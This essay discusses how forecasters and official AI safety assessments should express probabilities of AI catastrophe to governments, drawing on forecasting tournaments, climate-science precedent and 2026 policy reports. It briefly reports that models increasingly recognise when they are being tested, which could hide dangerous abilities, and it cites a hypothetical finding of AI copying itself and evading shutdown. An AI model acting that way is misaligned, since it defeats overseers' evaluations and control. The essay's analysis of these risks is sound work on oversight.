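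The study probably understates the harm of vague language, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its category, and Kennedy did not. But the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show that anyone can make fine distinctions about events decades away.

The official US scale defines "remote" as 1% to 5% and has no phrase for anything lower. An analyst using it would have to describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3% as "remote", which would hide an eightfold disagreement. This would lose information if the forecasts are reliable enough to distinguish such small probabilities, but otherwise it would only remove false precision.

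### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk of extinction by AI mean very little, because there are no similar past cases and no trusted theory to base them on. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power such an AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that has no bearing on whether people could control it.

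Only personal judgment remains, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

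Policymakers can't judge an estimate by the forecaster's record alone, because skill on one subject may not carry over to another. We wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Combining many estimates doesn't remove a bias the forecasters share. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

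That incentive was probably weak for the tournament's extinction estimates, since the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The argument about who becomes a forecaster is more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

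Their remaining reasons concern how governments use the numbers. A democratic government owes an explanation to those its policy burdens, such as companies that would lose access to openly released AI models, and "a forecaster said 3%" is a poor one. Officials can also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, roughly a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. And when billions of lives are at stake, even an unsupported 1% estimate seems to justify stopping AI development.

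Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't say that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Both points seem right. A government that declines to restrict AI is also acting on a belief about the risk, even if it doesn't express that belief as a number.

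### What explicit numbers are for

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more modest case for published risk estimates. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that people in congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. He sees published estimates as a starting point, since someone who is much less worried than the experts can say so and explain what the experts got wrong. Karger accepts that both the experts and the superforecasters may be mistaken, and that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very small probabilities well.

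His best example comes from the eight-week project on AI risk. The sceptics and the concerned participants were far apart on the risk this century but close on the risk over 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would be dangerous, but without numbers it would have seemed to be about whether AI is dangerous at all. Some of the agreement may arise because the 1,000-year question was broader and included outcomes short of extinction and harm from deliberate misuse. Still, a government could learn from the agreement that even sceptics see a reason to prepare.

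Karger compares this with economic policy. Since the 1960s, professional forecasters have predicted inflation, growth and unemployment in a regular US survey. He wants researchers to track beliefs about existential risks, and about which policies would reduce them, in the same way. He wants governments to use the results as one source of advice among several.

He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that officials need reasons as well as numbers. US intelligence agencies experimented with prediction markets but did not use the results in their reports, partly because decision-makers wanted explanations. Analysts also had little to gain from taking part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one.

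The two positions are closer than they look, because a government needs to know the range of estimates to find policies that make sense across it. Suppose the government considers only the risk of extinction and takes 0.38% and 3% as the limits. A precaution that is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1% is justified at both figures, and one that is worth its cost only above 10% is justified at neither. The government has to decide which estimate to believe only when a precaution's threshold falls between the two, such as at 2%. Rough numbers are enough for this, although the true risk could lie outside the range.

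### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have advised governments under uncertainty for much longer than AI researchers have, and critics often accuse them of alarmism. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have more often erred "on the side of least drama". The paper attributes this to the high value scientists place on restraint, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

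In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank much further than the IPCC's models had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, though permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

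A case from 1992 suggests how this caution develops. In February of that year, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

The other case is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The panel knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models predicted. It could not model the change reliably, so it assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant and added a caveat. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

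If the higher estimates are right, the IPCC's range was too narrow (overconfidence) and centred too low (directional error). Caution about which evidence to include can therefore make a forecast overconfident.

Brysse and colleagues also report evidence against their thesis. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a greater rise in sea level than occurred, and the IPCC's later statements about hurricanes were close to those of other experts. Brysse and colleagues had only a few projections to examine.

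The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls their examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer what they can quantify and should add better caveats, not an aversion to drama. He also points to dramatic predictions that failed, including forecasts in the 2010s that Arctic sea ice would soon vanish, which extended a curve without a physical basis. He warns that the theory gives people an excuse to dismiss any scientist who doubts an exciting disaster story.

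A commenter, Stefan, replied that such bold predictions are exceptions, and that writing by consensus favours statements mild enough for many scientists to accept. This is a fair answer, because Schmidt's counterexamples come from individual scientists, whereas Brysse and colleagues mainly discuss official assessments. But Schmidt's explanation fits the ice-sheet case at least as well as Brysse and colleagues' does. The IPCC left out what it couldn't model, and it might have done the same if the omitted part had been reassuring.

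The comparison with AI holds in some respects. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, much as the IPCC underestimated sea-level rise. AI evaluators also rely on what they can measure, and their tests may miss the abilities that matter most. Official reports on AI, like those of the IPCC, need the agreement of many experts.

The comparison with climate science fails because nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe against yearly measurements, which is how scientists find out whether old sea level projections were too low. Climate scientists also agree on the basic physics of warming, while AI researchers dispute how a catastrophe would happen and whether it could.

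The social pressures may differ too. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, some people who work on AI safety state a high probability of doom to show their commitment, the reverse of the restraint Brysse and colleagues describe. Forecasters have also overestimated at least one of AI's dangers, expecting it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. The climate record is therefore a reason to check AI assessments for a bias towards reassurance, but not to assume one and raise every estimate.

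### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though neither necessarily agrees with all of it.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations.

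The International AI Safety Report 2026 says in its summary that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That covers almost everything that could happen. A minister can't tell whether the report puts the chance of dramatic acceleration at 5% or 50%, though the two would call for very different preparations. The main text is more specific than that of the first edition, because it adds four scenarios and a set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

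They report that companies added safeguards to several models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They repeat this imprecise phrase from the companies' own reports without clarifying it.

By contrast, the summary is firm about the risks of losing control of AI, stating that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Yet the authors also warn that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If tests can miss such abilities, a claim that they are absent should come with a probability.

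The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The assessment covered research published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026 the comparable figure was probably several hours. An official who read the assessment late in 2026 would have underestimated AI's abilities, however carefully it was written.

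In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the dilemma more urgently, warning in its *Preliminary Report* that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. UN News (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that governments should "not wait".

Not all governments see uncertainty about AI's risks as a reason to slow development. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, acknowledged "significant evidence gaps" but wrote that countries must address them alongside innovation. He treated uncertainty as a reason for more research and did not suggest slowing development in the meantime.

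The US government has acted before gathering evidence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the model's abilities were assessed. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber abilities.

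A temporary limit like this avoids much of the dilemma because it delays public access to a safe model only briefly and gives fewer people the chance to misuse a dangerous one. The limit works only if the tests are good enough to change the decision.

In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy may keep companies from training models to pass the tests, but it also means nobody outside government can know how much doubt is enough to justify a restriction.

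Anthropic has since proposed a longer delay for a different purpose. It asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). A fixed period limits what is lost if the fear is mistaken, but Congress would need to decide in advance what it hoped to learn in that time.

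### Reporting doubt without blurring the estimate

Assessors can give policymakers a clear estimate and still show how unsure they are, most simply by stating a number with a range. An assessor might write that there is a 15% chance that criminals will use a certain AI model to shut down a hospital within a year, and that reasonable readings of the evidence give figures from 5% to 30%. The range shows how far experts disagree or how thin the evidence is. It should not replace the 15%, because officials given only the range will quote 30% if they want to act and 5% if they don't.

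A statement of confidence can't replace a probability. Friedman and colleagues point out that we can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In a 2017 report, two US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election, and a third had "moderate confidence". The report's main judgments gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell whether the third agency thought the claim less likely or just had weaker sources.

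Assessors should also say what would change the estimate, and by how much. For the hospital forecast, they might plan a test with a 22% chance of a worrying result, which would raise the estimate to 40%. A reassuring result would lower it to 8%. An official who would take the precaution at any risk above 5% can then see there is no reason to wait for the test.

The AI sceptics in Karger's project would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030. An official who knows this can pay someone to look for evidence of these abilities, since finding it would raise even the sceptics' estimate tenfold.

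Finally, assessors should publish a score for their past forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich does something similar on a small scale. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the ninth in an annual series, he says he makes predictions each year and later grades them. Grading predictions as right or wrong makes it harder for people to forget their failures, but it can reveal underconfidence only if the predictions include probabilities.

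Each edition of the international assessment could include 50 such forecasts and score those from the previous edition. The scores would not show whether an estimate of extinction risk was right, but they would help officials interpret the assessment's language. If only four of the first 100 events it called "unlikely" had happened, a minister would know that the word meant closer to 4% than to 30%.
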